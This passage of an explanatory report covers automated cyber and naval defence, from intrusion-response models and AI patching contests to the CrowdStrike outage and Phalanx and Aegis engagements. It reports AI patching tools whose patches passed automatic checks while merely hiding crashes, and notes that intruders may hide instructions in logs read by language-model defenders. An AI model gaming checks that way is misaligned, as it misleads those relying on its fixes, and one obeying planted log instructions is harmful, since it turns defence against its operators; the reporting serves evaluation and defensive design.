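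The model is a partially observed Markov decision process. "Partially observed" means the defender never directly sees whether there is an intruder, and "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Each time step lasts 30 seconds. L is the number of stops needed to defeat the attacker, and l is the number left.

| Element | In Hammar and Stadler's model |
|---|---|
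| State | No intrusion, an intrusion under way, or the end of the episode |
| Observation | The stops left, and the numbers of severe alerts, milder alerts and log-in attempts in the latest step |
| Action | Continue, or use the next stop |
| Reward for continuing | 1 point for keeping the service running, minus 10/L if an intrusion is under way |
| Reward for stopping | 50/(4l) points if an intrusion is under way, otherwise nothing |

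The stops come in a fixed order. The first revokes all users' certificates, so the attacker loses access to compromised accounts. The second blocks addresses that the detector has flagged, and the third blocks all outside traffic, including traffic from customers.

In each step there is a 1% chance that an intrusion begins. If b is the defender's earlier estimate, the chance before looking at new alerts is q = b + 0.01 × (1 − b). The defender then applies Bayes' theorem:

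new b = rq / (rq + 1 − q)

Here r is the probability of the observed alerts during an intrusion divided by their probability in normal operation. If the estimated probability of an intrusion starts at 5%, one step with r = 20 raises it to 56%, and a second raises it to 96%. Two half-minute steps with moderately suspicious alerts can therefore justify a response that neither would justify alone.

Hammar and Stadler proved that when the defender can act only once, the best policy is to act when the estimated probability of an intrusion passes a fixed threshold. When the defender can take several actions in sequence, each has its own threshold, which is never lower than the one before. Blocking all outside traffic comes after revoking certificates, so it requires at least as much evidence. The proof for several actions also assumes, roughly, that more alerts always make an intrusion more likely.

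With one stop, a false response loses 1 point of service. During an intrusion, stopping earns 12.5 points and continuing loses 9, a difference of 21.5. The simple threshold rule would therefore set the threshold at 1/(1 + 21.5), or about 4%. That is far too low because the last stop ends the episode, so a false one also gives up all the service that would have followed. On average, 100 steps pass before an intrusion begins. When Hammar and Stadler tuned an older single-threshold method for comparison, they settled on 75%. A defender who applies the simple rule has to count all the service a false response prevents, including later service.

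Hammar and Stadler's program finds the thresholds by starting with random values and nudging them in two opposite directions. It plays one simulated episode with each version, moves the thresholds towards the better result and repeats this for 10,000 episodes. Hammar and Stadler took the alert statistics from an emulated network, in which real software ran on virtual copies of 31 components. They tested the learned policies on the same network against three scripted attackers. The policies stopped nearly every intrusion and did much better than acting on every alert. They were more likely to act too early against the two stealthier attackers, whose alerts looked much like normal traffic.

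The test favoured the defender because the alert statistics came from the same emulated network. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that the attackers also never changed their plans, and that the program learned when to act but not which action to choose.

### The CAGE challenges

Researchers mainly use the CAGE challenges to compare defenders that choose their own actions. The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, has run the challenges since 2021, using a simulator called CybORG. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the first two challenges, which involve a small company network, and the third, which involves a network of drones. In the company networks, a defender can inspect a machine, remove malicious software, restore the machine from a clean copy or set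 up decoys. Defenders are scored by penalties, so the best possible score is zero.

*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a winning entry's scores over 1,000 episodes against each of three attackers. Over 100 steps, it averaged −8.09 against an attacker that heads straight for the most important server and −4.58 against one that wanders through the network. It scored zero against the third, which does nothing, so it raised no false alarms that were penalised. These averages don't rule out occasional compromises of the most important server, although the paper concludes that on average it was never compromised. The entry loses 10 points for each step an intruder is on that server, so an attacker that held it for 50 steps in one episode out of 100 would lower the average score by only 5 points.

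The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence project, run by the defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, funded *CybORG++* (2024), an enhanced version of the same simulator for developing defensive agents. A better simulator makes training easier, but it can't establish how a trained agent would perform on a live military network.

The fourth challenge is more realistic. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes a team of defenders that protects several connected networks while simulated staff go about their work and sometimes fall for phishing emails. The team loses points when staff can't use the network. When Rice and colleagues reran the two best-known defenders for this challenge, KEEP scored −191 and H-MARL Expert scored −131, close to the published −194 and −130.

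The scores are less informative than they look. KEEP chooses partly at random, and two identical copies scored up to 14.9 points apart on the same set of episodes. Fewer than 5 points separate first and second place on the challenge's leaderboard. The simulator also deducts a point whenever a defender orders a machine restored. The published reward tables omit this deduction, which makes up 41% of KEEP's penalty. Rice and colleagues wrote a simple rule to direct KEEP's restorations. By KEEP's own criterion, 65% of the rule's restorations were correct, compared with 46% of KEEP's. The rule also recovered more machines than KEEP but scored 333 points lower, almost entirely because of the deduction for ordering restorations.

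Much of that penalty was for orders that never took effect. If an agent is still busy with one action, the simulator discards the next order without an error message, but still penalises it if it was for a restoration. When the rule held its orders until the agent was free, its score was too close to KEEP's to tell the two apart. Software on a real network should confirm that each command has worked before sending the next one.

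Rice and colleagues also made the attacker more aggressive. Its chance of choosing to exploit a machine it had scanned rose from 50% to 80%, and it kept returning to machines it already controlled. Both defenders lost about six times as many points. Some of that increase was unavoidable, because the new attacker spent more time on the most damaging actions. But a defender's score against one scripted attacker is a poor predictor of how well it will perform against another.

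### A test on 37 machines

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested defenders in conditions closer to those of a working network. They used the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range, a network of virtual machines for exercises. It had 37 machines, simulated staff who sent emails and opened files, and an automated attacker called Lore. Among the earlier studies they reviewed, those that tested learned defenders on emulated networks had used fewer than ten machines.

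Every 30 seconds, a defender received new alerts and could shut down a machine or cut it off from other parts of the network. The penalty was the damage from machines Lore controlled plus the disruption from machines the defender had shut down or cut off. One defender followed a fixed rule and acted on every alert. Two others had learned in a simulator, one from perfect alerts and the other from alerts that were wrong 1% of the time. Five people experienced in reading security logs did the same job from a dashboard. The table gives average penalties with the simulated staff at work, and lower is better.

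| Defender | Damage, direct attacker | Disruption, direct attacker | Total, direct attacker | Total, exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned from perfect alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned from some false alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 2,875 |

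Against the attacker that took the direct route, doing nothing beat every automated defender and did about as well as the human defenders. The better of the two learned defenders prevented 1,228 points of damage but caused 4,157 points of disruption, which would be worthwhile only if damage counted for more than three times as much. Against the attacker that explored the whole network, the same defender beat doing nothing, but the human defenders' penalty was a third of its total.

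False alerts account for most of the difference. When staff were at work, false alerts appeared at a rate of 3.3% per check for each type of attack step, over three times the rate in the better defender's training. The defender that had never seen a false alert in training treated every one as real. Training with some false alerts led the other defender to wait in 94% of steps instead of 85%. A company that trains a defender in a simulator should therefore include false alerts at the rate its own network produces them.

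The test also put quick decisions at a disadvantage because neither command could be undone, so a mistaken shutdown kept reducing the score for the rest of the two hours. People had plenty of time to decide, since an attacker facing no defence needed about two hours to reach its goal. Five people are too few for a precise comparison, and none of them faced an attack that was over in minutes. Both CAGE and the Swedish test used artificial networks, so neither measures how often the playbooks in live use stop intruders or cut off innocent staff.

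### Defenders built on language models

A language model can defend a network using general security knowledge instead of learning that network from scratch. *COHORT* (2026) presents this as an answer to two weaknesses of reinforcement learning, whose policies are hard to explain and to move to another network. A typical language-model defender reads an alert, looks up related log entries, forms a hypothesis about the attack and proposes an action with a written explanation. The explanation makes the proposal easier to review, but it may not reflect why the model actually chose the action.

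Models can also invent facts, such as by referring to a file that doesn't exist or misstating what a command does. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025), Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu tried to reduce these errors by training a small model further on incident response, giving it relevant information to consult, and having it predict the consequences of several possible actions before choosing one. Its recovery times were up to 22% shorter than those of the leading general models at the time. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, planning for longer can make the chance of an invented step as small as desired. There is time for this when recovery takes hours, but not when a key can lead to theft in five minutes.

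A language model can also help train another program. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), the model suggests how to treat each machine in the first two CAGE networks, and the program being trained earns a bonus whenever it follows a suggestion. The model can guide the program this way without having to answer during an attack.

When a model responds to live alerts, engineers can prevent it from changing the network directly. The agents in *PocketAgents* (2026) investigate an attack and write a report in a fixed format. A separate file for each agent lists the actions its reports may request, and ordinary software checks each request against that list before acting on it. If the list allows an agent to block an address but not to disable an account, the software will reject any request to disable one, whatever the model writes. This matters because intruders may try to hide instructions in the logs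 the model reads. The check doesn't assess whether a permitted action is a good idea, so an intruder might still get the model to block a harmless address.

### Automated patching

In August 2025, seven teams competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. The teams' systems together found 54 of them and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task.

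The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches shortly after the final. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later study based on the full competition records, reports 25 flaws, 12 of them patched.

Reliability mattered more than speed in the final. Team Atlanta won with 393 points, against 219 for the runner-up, largely because its system kept working for all 143 hours. Two strong rivals scored little after the middle of the contest. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause was one program, Wireshark, whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space.

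The patches were often wrong in ways that automatic tests missed. Even the first- and second-placed systems got 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler AI patching tools on the same flaws. Experts rejected 38% and 46% of these tools' patches that had passed every automatic check. Some hid a crash without repairing its cause, for example by cutting off an endless loop after a set number of rounds. One changed how a program unpacked links between files, and another caused a memory leak.

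If one patch in six is wrong and the errors are independent, a company that installs ten without review has about an 84% chance of installing at least one bad one. Some bad patches leave the flaw open, and others break the program. One team, Shellphish, had no incorrect patches, possibly because its system spent five minutes testing each patched program with many unusual inputs before submitting it. Zhang and colleagues caution that the team may also have submitted fewer risky patches or had easier flaws to fix.

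The 45 minutes covers writing and submitting a patch, not installing it on running systems. That is still much shorter than the four days between the announcement of the PaperCut flaws and the large campaign that exploited them, though it would be too slow to help against a worm like Slammer.

### Limiting the damage of a wrong response

Detectors and patching systems sometimes make mistakes, so engineers also limit how much harm a wrong response can do, for example by capping the number of machines it can affect. A company might let its software isolate up to five laptops an hour and require approval for more. A faulty rule then can't disconnect the whole office, and an attacker who tries to trigger a shutdown achieves less. But a fast worm can infect far more than five machines in an hour, so the limit has to be higher when the software has strong evidence, such as an exact match with a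 known worm.

Many companies also exempt from automatic isolation critical machines such as the server that handles log-ins or a computer that monitors patients. An intruder who reaches one of these machines won't be isolated automatically. In the Swedish test, Lore started from a machine that the defenders could neither see nor touch, so they could never drive it out completely. For exempt machines, a milder response, such as blocking one suspicious connection, may be better than none.

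Automatic expiry ends a response after a set time unless someone renews it. If defence software isolates a hospital server at two in the morning and nobody answers the alert, the server might reconnect after 20 minutes. This limits the disruption from a false alarm, but an intruder can wait for the server to reconnect. Expiry makes more sense where a long interruption would do more harm than letting an intruder resume after a short delay. A laptop, by contrast, can stay isolated until someone has checked it.

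Rollback means returning a system to its earlier state. To do this, the software must record that state before it acts, for example by saving the firewall rules it replaces or the version of the program it patches. It also needs a way to reach the machine afterwards, which is why isolation usually leaves open one link to the security team. Staff should practise the whole procedure, since an unpractised rollback may take hours.

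Patches, detection rules and other changes meant for every machine need a staged release. The company installs the change on a few machines first, waits to see whether anything breaks, and only then continues with larger groups.

### The CrowdStrike outage

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that caused a worldwide computer outage. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the update, which was not a response to an attack, as part of regular operations, meant to help the company's Windows software gather data on possible new attack techniques.

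The Hacker News (2024) traces the CrowdStrike crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs and a failure in the company's checking software, which had approved the faulty file. The new detection rules used 21 inputs, but the program that read them received only 20. When it tried to read the missing input, it accessed memory outside its permitted area and crashed, which also crashed Windows. More than 8 million Windows systems began restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

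CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it, which protected machines that hadn't yet received it but did not repair those that had. Many of the affected machines could not stay running long enough to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows software was back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

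If CrowdStrike had released the file in stages, sending it first to 1% of those 8 million systems and waiting, only about 80,000 would have crashed. The company later added acceptance checks, automated tests for its existing types of detection rule, and more release stages, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

Waiting an hour between stages does little harm when an update only gathers data, but during an outbreak like Slammer it would let the worm reach most machines before they were protected. Companies can partly avoid this by preparing emergency blocks in advance, testing them in stages and storing them on every machine. When a worm appears, they only have to send a short command to switch on a tested block.

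## How a ship's combat system chooses targets and fires

Warship crews also prepare their fastest responses in advance. They enter rules into the ship's combat system, the computers that link its sensors, operators and weapons, and switch those rules on when an attack is likely. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for combat-system manuals, divides the system's work into detection, tracking and identification; threat evaluation and pairing threats with weapons; and engagement and its assessment. Threat evaluation begins once a tracked object has been assigned an identity.

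### Ranking the threats

A drone's danger depends first on how close it will come. If it is at distance R and its course is θ degrees off the line to the ship, it will pass at a distance of

R × sin θ

A drone 20 km away will pass 3.5 km from the ship if its heading is 10 degrees off a direct course, and 700 metres away if it is 2 degrees off. A small turn can put a passing aircraft on course to hit the ship, so the computer has to repeat the calculation as new radar data arrive. The computer also needs the time to impact and an estimate of the harm a hit would do, which for an escort includes harm to the tanker beside it.

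The computer ranks each track using its assigned identity, without checking whether that identity is correct. If somebody has labelled a returning jet a missile, as happened on *Gettysburg*, the computer ranks it as a missile. The ship can then fire on a friendly aircraft even if every later step works correctly.

### Which weapon for which drone

With several attackers and several weapons, the crew have to decide which weapon should engage which attacker. Mathematicians have studied this weapon-target assignment problem since the 1950s. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, write it as

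minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here Vⱼ is the value of threat j, which for a ship means the harm it would do if it got through. pᵢⱼ is the probability that one shot from weapon i destroys threat j, and xᵢⱼ is the number of shots weapon i fires at it. The product is the probability that every shot at threat j fails to destroy it, and the sum is the expected harm from all the threats. Each weapon i has a supply of Wᵢ shots, so Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Wᵢ.

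Suppose a ship facing three drones has time to fire one missile and one burst from a gun. Drone A would do 10 units of harm, B would do 8 and C would do 4. The missile has a 90% chance of destroying any of them. The gun has an 80% chance against A, 70% against C and 30% against B, which is flying at the edge of the gun's arc. Each weapon can engage any of the three drones, so there are nine ways to assign them. The table gives the expected harm for each.

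| | Gun at A | Gun at B | Gun at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at A | 12.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Missile at B | 6.8 | 14.6 | 12.0 |
| Missile at C | 10.4 | 16.0 | 18.1 |

The best choice is to fire the missile at B, the gun at A and nothing at C, which leaves 10 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.1 + 4 = 6.8 units of expected harm. If the crew instead fired the missile at A, the most dangerous drone, they would do best to aim the gun at C, and would face 10.2 units, 50% more. The expected harm is higher because only the missile is likely to stop B.

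A computer can check nine combinations almost instantly, but the number grows very quickly with more weapons and drones. Twenty weapons with one shot each can engage twenty drones in 20²⁰ ways, or about 10²⁶. A computer checking a billion combinations a second would need more than three billion years. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

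That result concerns the worst cases, and a good method rarely has to check every combination. It can calculate the least harm that any assignment in a group could leave, and discard the whole group if a better assignment is already known. Ahuja and colleagues used this approach to find the exact answer for 80 weapons and 80 targets, but it took 58,477 seconds, more than 16 hours. Their approximate method took 0.156 seconds on the same problem and came within 0.0003% of the best possible result. It starts from a reasonable assignment and keeps moving weapons between targets as long as this reduces the expected harm. In the example with three drones, moving the gun from C to A and the missile from A to B would correct the crew's mistake.

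A simpler approximation, the maximum marginal return rule, gives each shot in turn to the target where it prevents the most harm, which is why the missile went to A. Ahuja and colleagues note that the rule always finds the best answer when all the weapons are identical, so it suits a ship with one kind of missile better than a ship with both missiles and guns. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) adapts the rule for several weapon carriers that share the calculation and exchange few messages, which would help a group of ships with unreliable data links.

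Exact methods have also become much faster. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports a method that takes seconds to solve problems that used to take hours, and that can handle 10,000 weapons and targets on a laptop. For a ship with a few weapons facing a few dozen attackers, the calculation is no longer the main difficulty.

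The formula's inputs are harder to get. Ahuja and colleagues had to test their methods on random values, with kill probabilities between 60% and 90%, because the real data are secret. Even a navy may not know how well a gun performs against a new kind of drone. In the example, a crew who wrongly believed that the gun had an 80% chance against B would fire the missile at A and the gun at B. They would expect 6.6 units of harm, but the true figure would be 10.6. The formula also assumes that shots miss independently of one another. On that assumption, two missiles with a 70% chance each should destroy a drone 91% of the time, but if both rely on the same bad track, the second will probably miss for the same reason as the first.

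### Saving ammunition

The formula describes a single round of shots. In the dynamic version of the problem, the crew fire some weapons, check the result and then decide what to fire next, which can save ammunition. If a crew fire two missiles at every drone, and each missile has a 70% chance of destroying its target, they destroy 91% of the drones. If they fire the second missile only after seeing the first miss, they still destroy 91% but use an average of 1.3 missiles per drone, so a hundred missiles last for about 77 drones instead of 50.

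Checking whether the first missile hit takes time, so a crew who detect a drone late may have to fire both missiles at once. Some versions of the problem reviewed in *Distributed Marginal Return* account for this time pressure, for example by lowering the chance of a kill as time passes.

A crew must also consider attacks that haven't started. Suppose the gun has a 70% chance of stopping a drone that would do 10 units of harm, and the missile has a 90% chance. Firing the missile instead of the gun prevents 2 more units of harm on average. If saving the missile would prevent 5 units in an attack the next day, the crew should use the gun now. *Carney*'s crew made this kind of choice when they used their five-inch gun to save missiles. Planners can't know the exact value of a saved missile, but they can estimate it beforehand. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure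 Protection* (2026) finds that existing assignment models are suitable for both planning and running a defence against air attack.

### Missiles, guns and newer weapons

The table compares the main layers of defence against drones. The costs are rough, and the times exclude how long the crew takes to decide. For the newer weapons, the last column gives a dated milestone, because their use changes quickly and navies publish little about it.

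| Layer | Time to take effect | Cost of one engagement | Shots available | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor missiles | About 20 seconds at 13 km | $1 million to $2 million or more | Dozens | In regular combat use |
| Five-inch gun | Around 10 seconds at 5 km | Thousands of dollars | Hundreds of shells | Fired in the Strait of Hormuz in May 2026 |
| Close-in gun | About 3 seconds to react and 2 for the rounds to travel 2 km | About $3,000 for 100 rounds | Roughly 5 to 15 bursts before reloading | Fired in the Strait of Hormuz in May 2026 |
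| Interceptor drones | Longer than a missile over the same distance | Around $100,000 or more | A few per launcher | On some US destroyers from 2025 |
| Jamming | Almost immediate, if it works | Almost nothing | No ammunition needed | Standard equipment on warships |
| Lasers | No flight time, but several seconds of steady aim | The fuel that generates the power | Limited by power and cooling | A US destroyer's laser hit a test drone in 2024 |
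| Armed uncrewed surface vessels | Depends on their weapons | The missile, and perhaps the boat | A few missiles | Ukraine says one shot down a helicopter in December 2024 |

The US officials who described the fighting of 7 May 2026 mentioned ships' guns and helicopters but no lasers, interceptor drones or armed uncrewed boats. They may have left out secret equipment, but their account suggests that crews still depended mainly on older weapons.

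Firing a $2 million missile at a drone that costs a few tens of thousands can be worthwhile, because it protects the crew and a ship worth far more than the missile. The number of missiles left matters more than their price, because a destroyer normally has to return to port to reload its launchers.

Jamming costs little, but it works only on drones that depend on a radio link or satellite navigation. A drone that steers by its own camera will keep coming. The crew also can't be sure that jamming has worked until the drone goes off course, so they have to start jamming early enough to leave time to fire a weapon if it fails.

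A laser doesn't run out of ammunition, but time limits how many drones it can stop. Suppose it can damage drones between 4,000 and 300 metres away and needs 8 seconds for each, including the time to turn to the next one. Drones flying at 50 metres a second cross that distance in 74 seconds, so the laser can stop nine that arrive together. Haze and sea spray weaken the beam and reduce that number. Several interceptor drones can fly at once, but the ship can carry only a limited number, and each needs time to reach its target.

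An uncrewed vessel stationed 10 km from the ship could attack drones earlier, and its radar could detect them beyond the ship's own horizon. The vessel would depend on a radio link that the enemy may jam. It would also need protection, since a boat with two missiles is defenceless after firing both.

### The rules a crew set beforehand

Many American warships, including *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg*, use the Aegis combat system. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as an automated system that works "from detection to kill" and can follow more than 100 targets. The crew control it through doctrine statements, each of which names conditions and the action the system takes automatically when a track meets them. The specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, likewise refers to doctrine that people enter by hand to adjust the system's automated reactions.

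The real settings are secret, but an invented statement shows how they work. It might tell the system to engage any track that

- is closing at more than 200 metres a second,
- is flying below 100 metres,
- is within 20 km of the ship,
- lies in the direction of the enemy coast, and
- has not returned a friendly IFF reply.

The speed condition excludes helicopters and light aircraft, but it also excludes a drone flying at 50 metres a second. If the crew lower the limit to 40 metres a second to include the drone, many helicopters qualify too. Restricting the rule to one direction protects friendly jets that approach from the other side, but an enemy can fly around the ship and attack from there. The IFF condition depends on the reliability of the equipment.

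A good rule therefore depends on knowing where friendly aircraft will be. TWZ reports that *Gettysburg*'s crew took no part in planning the strike the American jets were returning from that night. A crew in that position can't easily set directions and heights that keep the return route safe.

The crew also decide what the system does when a track meets the conditions. In manual operation, people select the track and the weapon and order the shot. In semi-automatic operation, the computer ranks the threats, pairs them with weapons and prepares to fire, but a person has to approve the shot. In automatic operation, the computer fires unless someone stops it. Since each doctrine statement covers only one class of track, the same ship can respond automatically to fast, low missiles, which leave less time to decide, while an officer approves every shot at a slow drone.

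American aircraft carriers and amphibious ships, which mostly lack Aegis, use the Ship Self-Defense System. A US Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, explains that the system combines data from separate radars, IFF and a sensor that detects radar and radio emissions. It merges these into one track for each object and ranks the threats by priority. It then either recommends an engagement to the operators or, in automatic mode, fires weapons, jams the attacker, launches decoys or combines these responses. Automatic mode saves the time operators would otherwise spend passing a target between consoles.

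### The Phalanx cycle

Phalanx can work without the ship's main combat system. It needs little from the ship except electricity and cooling water, so it may still be able to fire after damage elsewhere has disabled other weapons.

A search antenna inside the mount's white dome first measures each object's distance, direction, height and speed. The gun's computer discards objects that are moving away. For the rest, it checks whether the object is heading for the ship or could turn and hit it, and whether its speed is between a minimum and a maximum. If an object passes these tests, the mount turns towards it, and a second antenna with a narrower view takes over at about 8 km. According to Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, the mount turns at about 115 degrees a second and takes roughly 3 seconds to react to a new target. When the target is about 2 km away, the gun fires if it is in automatic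 mode. Otherwise it recommends firing and waits for the operator.

The radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target, and the computer uses the gap between them to correct the aim. If the rounds pass 2 metres to the left of a target 1,000 metres away, the computer shifts the aim about a tenth of a degree to the right. This correction works whether the error came from wind, a worn barrel or a slight misalignment.

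The correction takes effect after a short delay because the corrected rounds have to reach the missile. Rounds leave the gun at about 1,100 metres a second. Even if they didn't slow down, they would need 1.4 seconds to meet a missile 2 km away that is approaching at 290 metres a second. At 75 rounds a second, the gun fires more than 100 rounds in that time. The delay halves when the missile is 1 km away, so the correction helps most at short range.

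After a burst, the radar checks whether the target is still a threat, and the gun stops or fires again. This check can fail because wreckage may keep moving towards the ship. During an exercise in 1989, a Phalanx on the American ship *El Paso* destroyed a target drone and then fired again as the drone fell. Some of the rounds hit the bridge of another ship, *Iwo Jima*, and killed an officer.

The operator can choose the mode and adjust the speed limits, which involve the same trade-off between drones and helicopters as those in a doctrine statement. But the operator can't set the gun to exclude friendly aircraft, because it doesn't use IFF. A friendly jet that flies towards the ship within the speed limits qualifies as a target. The crew can protect it only by giving a hold-fire command or keeping the gun out of automatic mode. A hold-fire command given during a burst comes late, because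 the gun fires 100 rounds in 1.3 seconds.

Ammunition limits how many targets even the fastest gun can engage. Naval Gazing estimates that the original 980-round magazine was enough for about five. At the same number of rounds per target, the newer 1,550-round magazine would be enough for about eight, or fifteen if each burst used only 100 rounds.

### The *Stark*: a gun that stayed on standby

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the US frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. *Stark*'s Phalanx gun never fired. The Navy's investigation (U.S. Navy, 2018, redacted version) found that the gun was still on standby when the missiles hit. The technician who should have been operating it had left the room on personal business.

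The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* gives the main times. The distances are in nautical miles.

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:02 | The fighter's radar briefly locks on to *Stark* |
| 21:03 | An operator asks to warn the fighter by radio; the officer in charge tells him to wait |
| 21:05 | The fighter turns towards the ship at 32.5 miles |
| 21:07 | It fires the first missile from 22.5 miles |
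| 21:08 | It fires the second; the crew put Phalanx on standby |
| 21:09 | The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

The crew had four minutes to respond after the fighter turned and two after the first launch. That was enough time to switch on an automatic gun, but they didn't recognise the attack until the last minute or so. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in nine months, and the crew expected this one to pass by too.

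The captain, Glenn Brindel, described the setting differently. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that he normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that weren't hostile. An unnamed official quoted in the same newspaper's *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* objected that the gun should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode. The lack of an alarm is less surprising if the gun was on standby, as the Navy found. In either setting, it could not have fired without a further command.

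Automatic mode might not have been enough, because the missiles approached near the limit of the arc the gun could cover, and the crew would probably also have needed to turn the ship. The gun was overdue for a calibration check, though the U.S. Naval Institute found no evidence that it was out of order. Brindel later argued that the ship's radars and electronics had failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. The Navy rejected this and blamed him and his officers.

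The Navy's explanation is more convincing, partly because three days earlier the crew of the destroyer *Coontz* had prepared to defend their ship without firing at an aircraft that turned out to be harmless. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, they asked it to identify itself, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. *Stark*'s crew could have kept the gun in manual mode until 21:05, which would have dealt with Brindel's reasonable worry about friendly aircraft, and then taken similar steps.

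### The *Jarrett* and the *Yugiri*: guns that hit friends

During the Gulf War, the frigate *Jarrett*'s Phalanx gun hit the American battleship *Missouri* while in automatic mode. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi shore battery fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at coalition ships off Kuwait. The British destroyer *Gloucester* shot it down. *Missouri* had also fired chaff, a cloud of material that reflects radar and can draw a missile away. The Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* records that *Jarrett*'s gun "malfunctioned and fired a quick burst at the chaff". *Missouri* was two to three miles away. Its former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the ship. One passed through a cabin, but nobody was hurt.

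The Department of Defense doesn't explain the malfunction. Chaff drifts with the wind, so a minimum speed suited to missiles should have excluded it. The gun may have measured the speed wrongly, or someone may have set the limit too low. Automatic mode alone doesn't explain the burst, because *Missouri*'s crew had switched their own four Phalanx mounts to the same mode and none fired, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*.

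The damage also depended on where the two ships were. The gun tests whether an object is a target, but it doesn't check for a ship behind that object. Most of the rounds in a burst miss, and those rounds can travel more than 5 km. Ships that may need to use automatic guns therefore have to stay out of each other's lines of fire, which is difficult when they sail close together for protection.

During an exercise in the Pacific on 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6E Intruder instead of the target it was towing for the ship's Phalanx guns. Both aviators ejected, and *Yugiri*'s crew rescued them. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reports that a Japanese inquiry found the gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position. The inquiry also faulted the captain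 for not noticing the mistake.

The press accounts of the inquiry don't specify which mode the gun was in. The officer's order suggests that a person allowed the gun to fire, but that person could have done so by approving a particular shot or by putting the gun in automatic mode. Japanese officials at first suspected a mechanical fault. They told The Virginian-Pilot that the gun's programming should have stopped it from shooting down the plane.

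The distance between the plane and the target is also disputed. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that American officials put it at about 2.5 miles and a Japanese official at 100 metres. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, the target would have been roughly 25 seconds behind it by the American estimate and about half a second behind by the Japanese one. The officer only had to wait if the American estimate was right, but if the Japanese one was, the exercise left almost no margin for error and a more careful order might not have been enough.

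Keeping the gun out of automatic mode prevented it from firing on friendly forces but left *Stark* without its protection. *Jarrett*'s gun was in automatic mode and hit a friendly ship. In each case the danger from an incoming missile lasted only minutes, so a crew could reduce both risks by using automatic mode only for that time, provided they noticed the attack and knew where friendly forces were.

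### Updating the software

After an engagement, engineers can use recordings to find out what the system did and when, as investigators did with the Aegis data from *Vincennes*. Phalanx also stores data from its engagements. Engineers can run the recorded radar data through a revised program to check whether it would have started a track sooner or rejected a false one. They also have to test the revised program on recordings of harmless traffic, because a change that detects drones earlier may create more false tracks.

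Some corrections are much quicker than others. A ship's crew can change a speed limit or a doctrine statement themselves, but new data about an enemy missile has to reach every ship that may encounter that missile. Changing the program takes longest because engineers have to check whether the change has affected any of the many sensors and weapons the combat system connects.

*Stark* had a receiver meant to recognise the radar signals of incoming missiles by comparing them with a stored library. The library included the Exocet, but the U.S. Naval Institute reports that the entry may have been faulty or old, a problem the Navy admitted. The operator had also switched off the receiver's audible missile alarm because it went off too easily and distracted him. Correcting the library would not have helped much while the alarm was off. Engineers would also have had to reduce false alarms to make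 the alarm useful again.

A faulty update like CrowdStrike's could disable a whole fleet's defences at once. Releasing updates in stages would reduce that risk, but most ships would wait longer for the fault in their current software to be fixed. During a war, a sensible compromise is to send urgent changes to crews as settings they can reverse, and to test changes to the program itself ashore before installing them.

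## What a human supervisor can contribute in seconds

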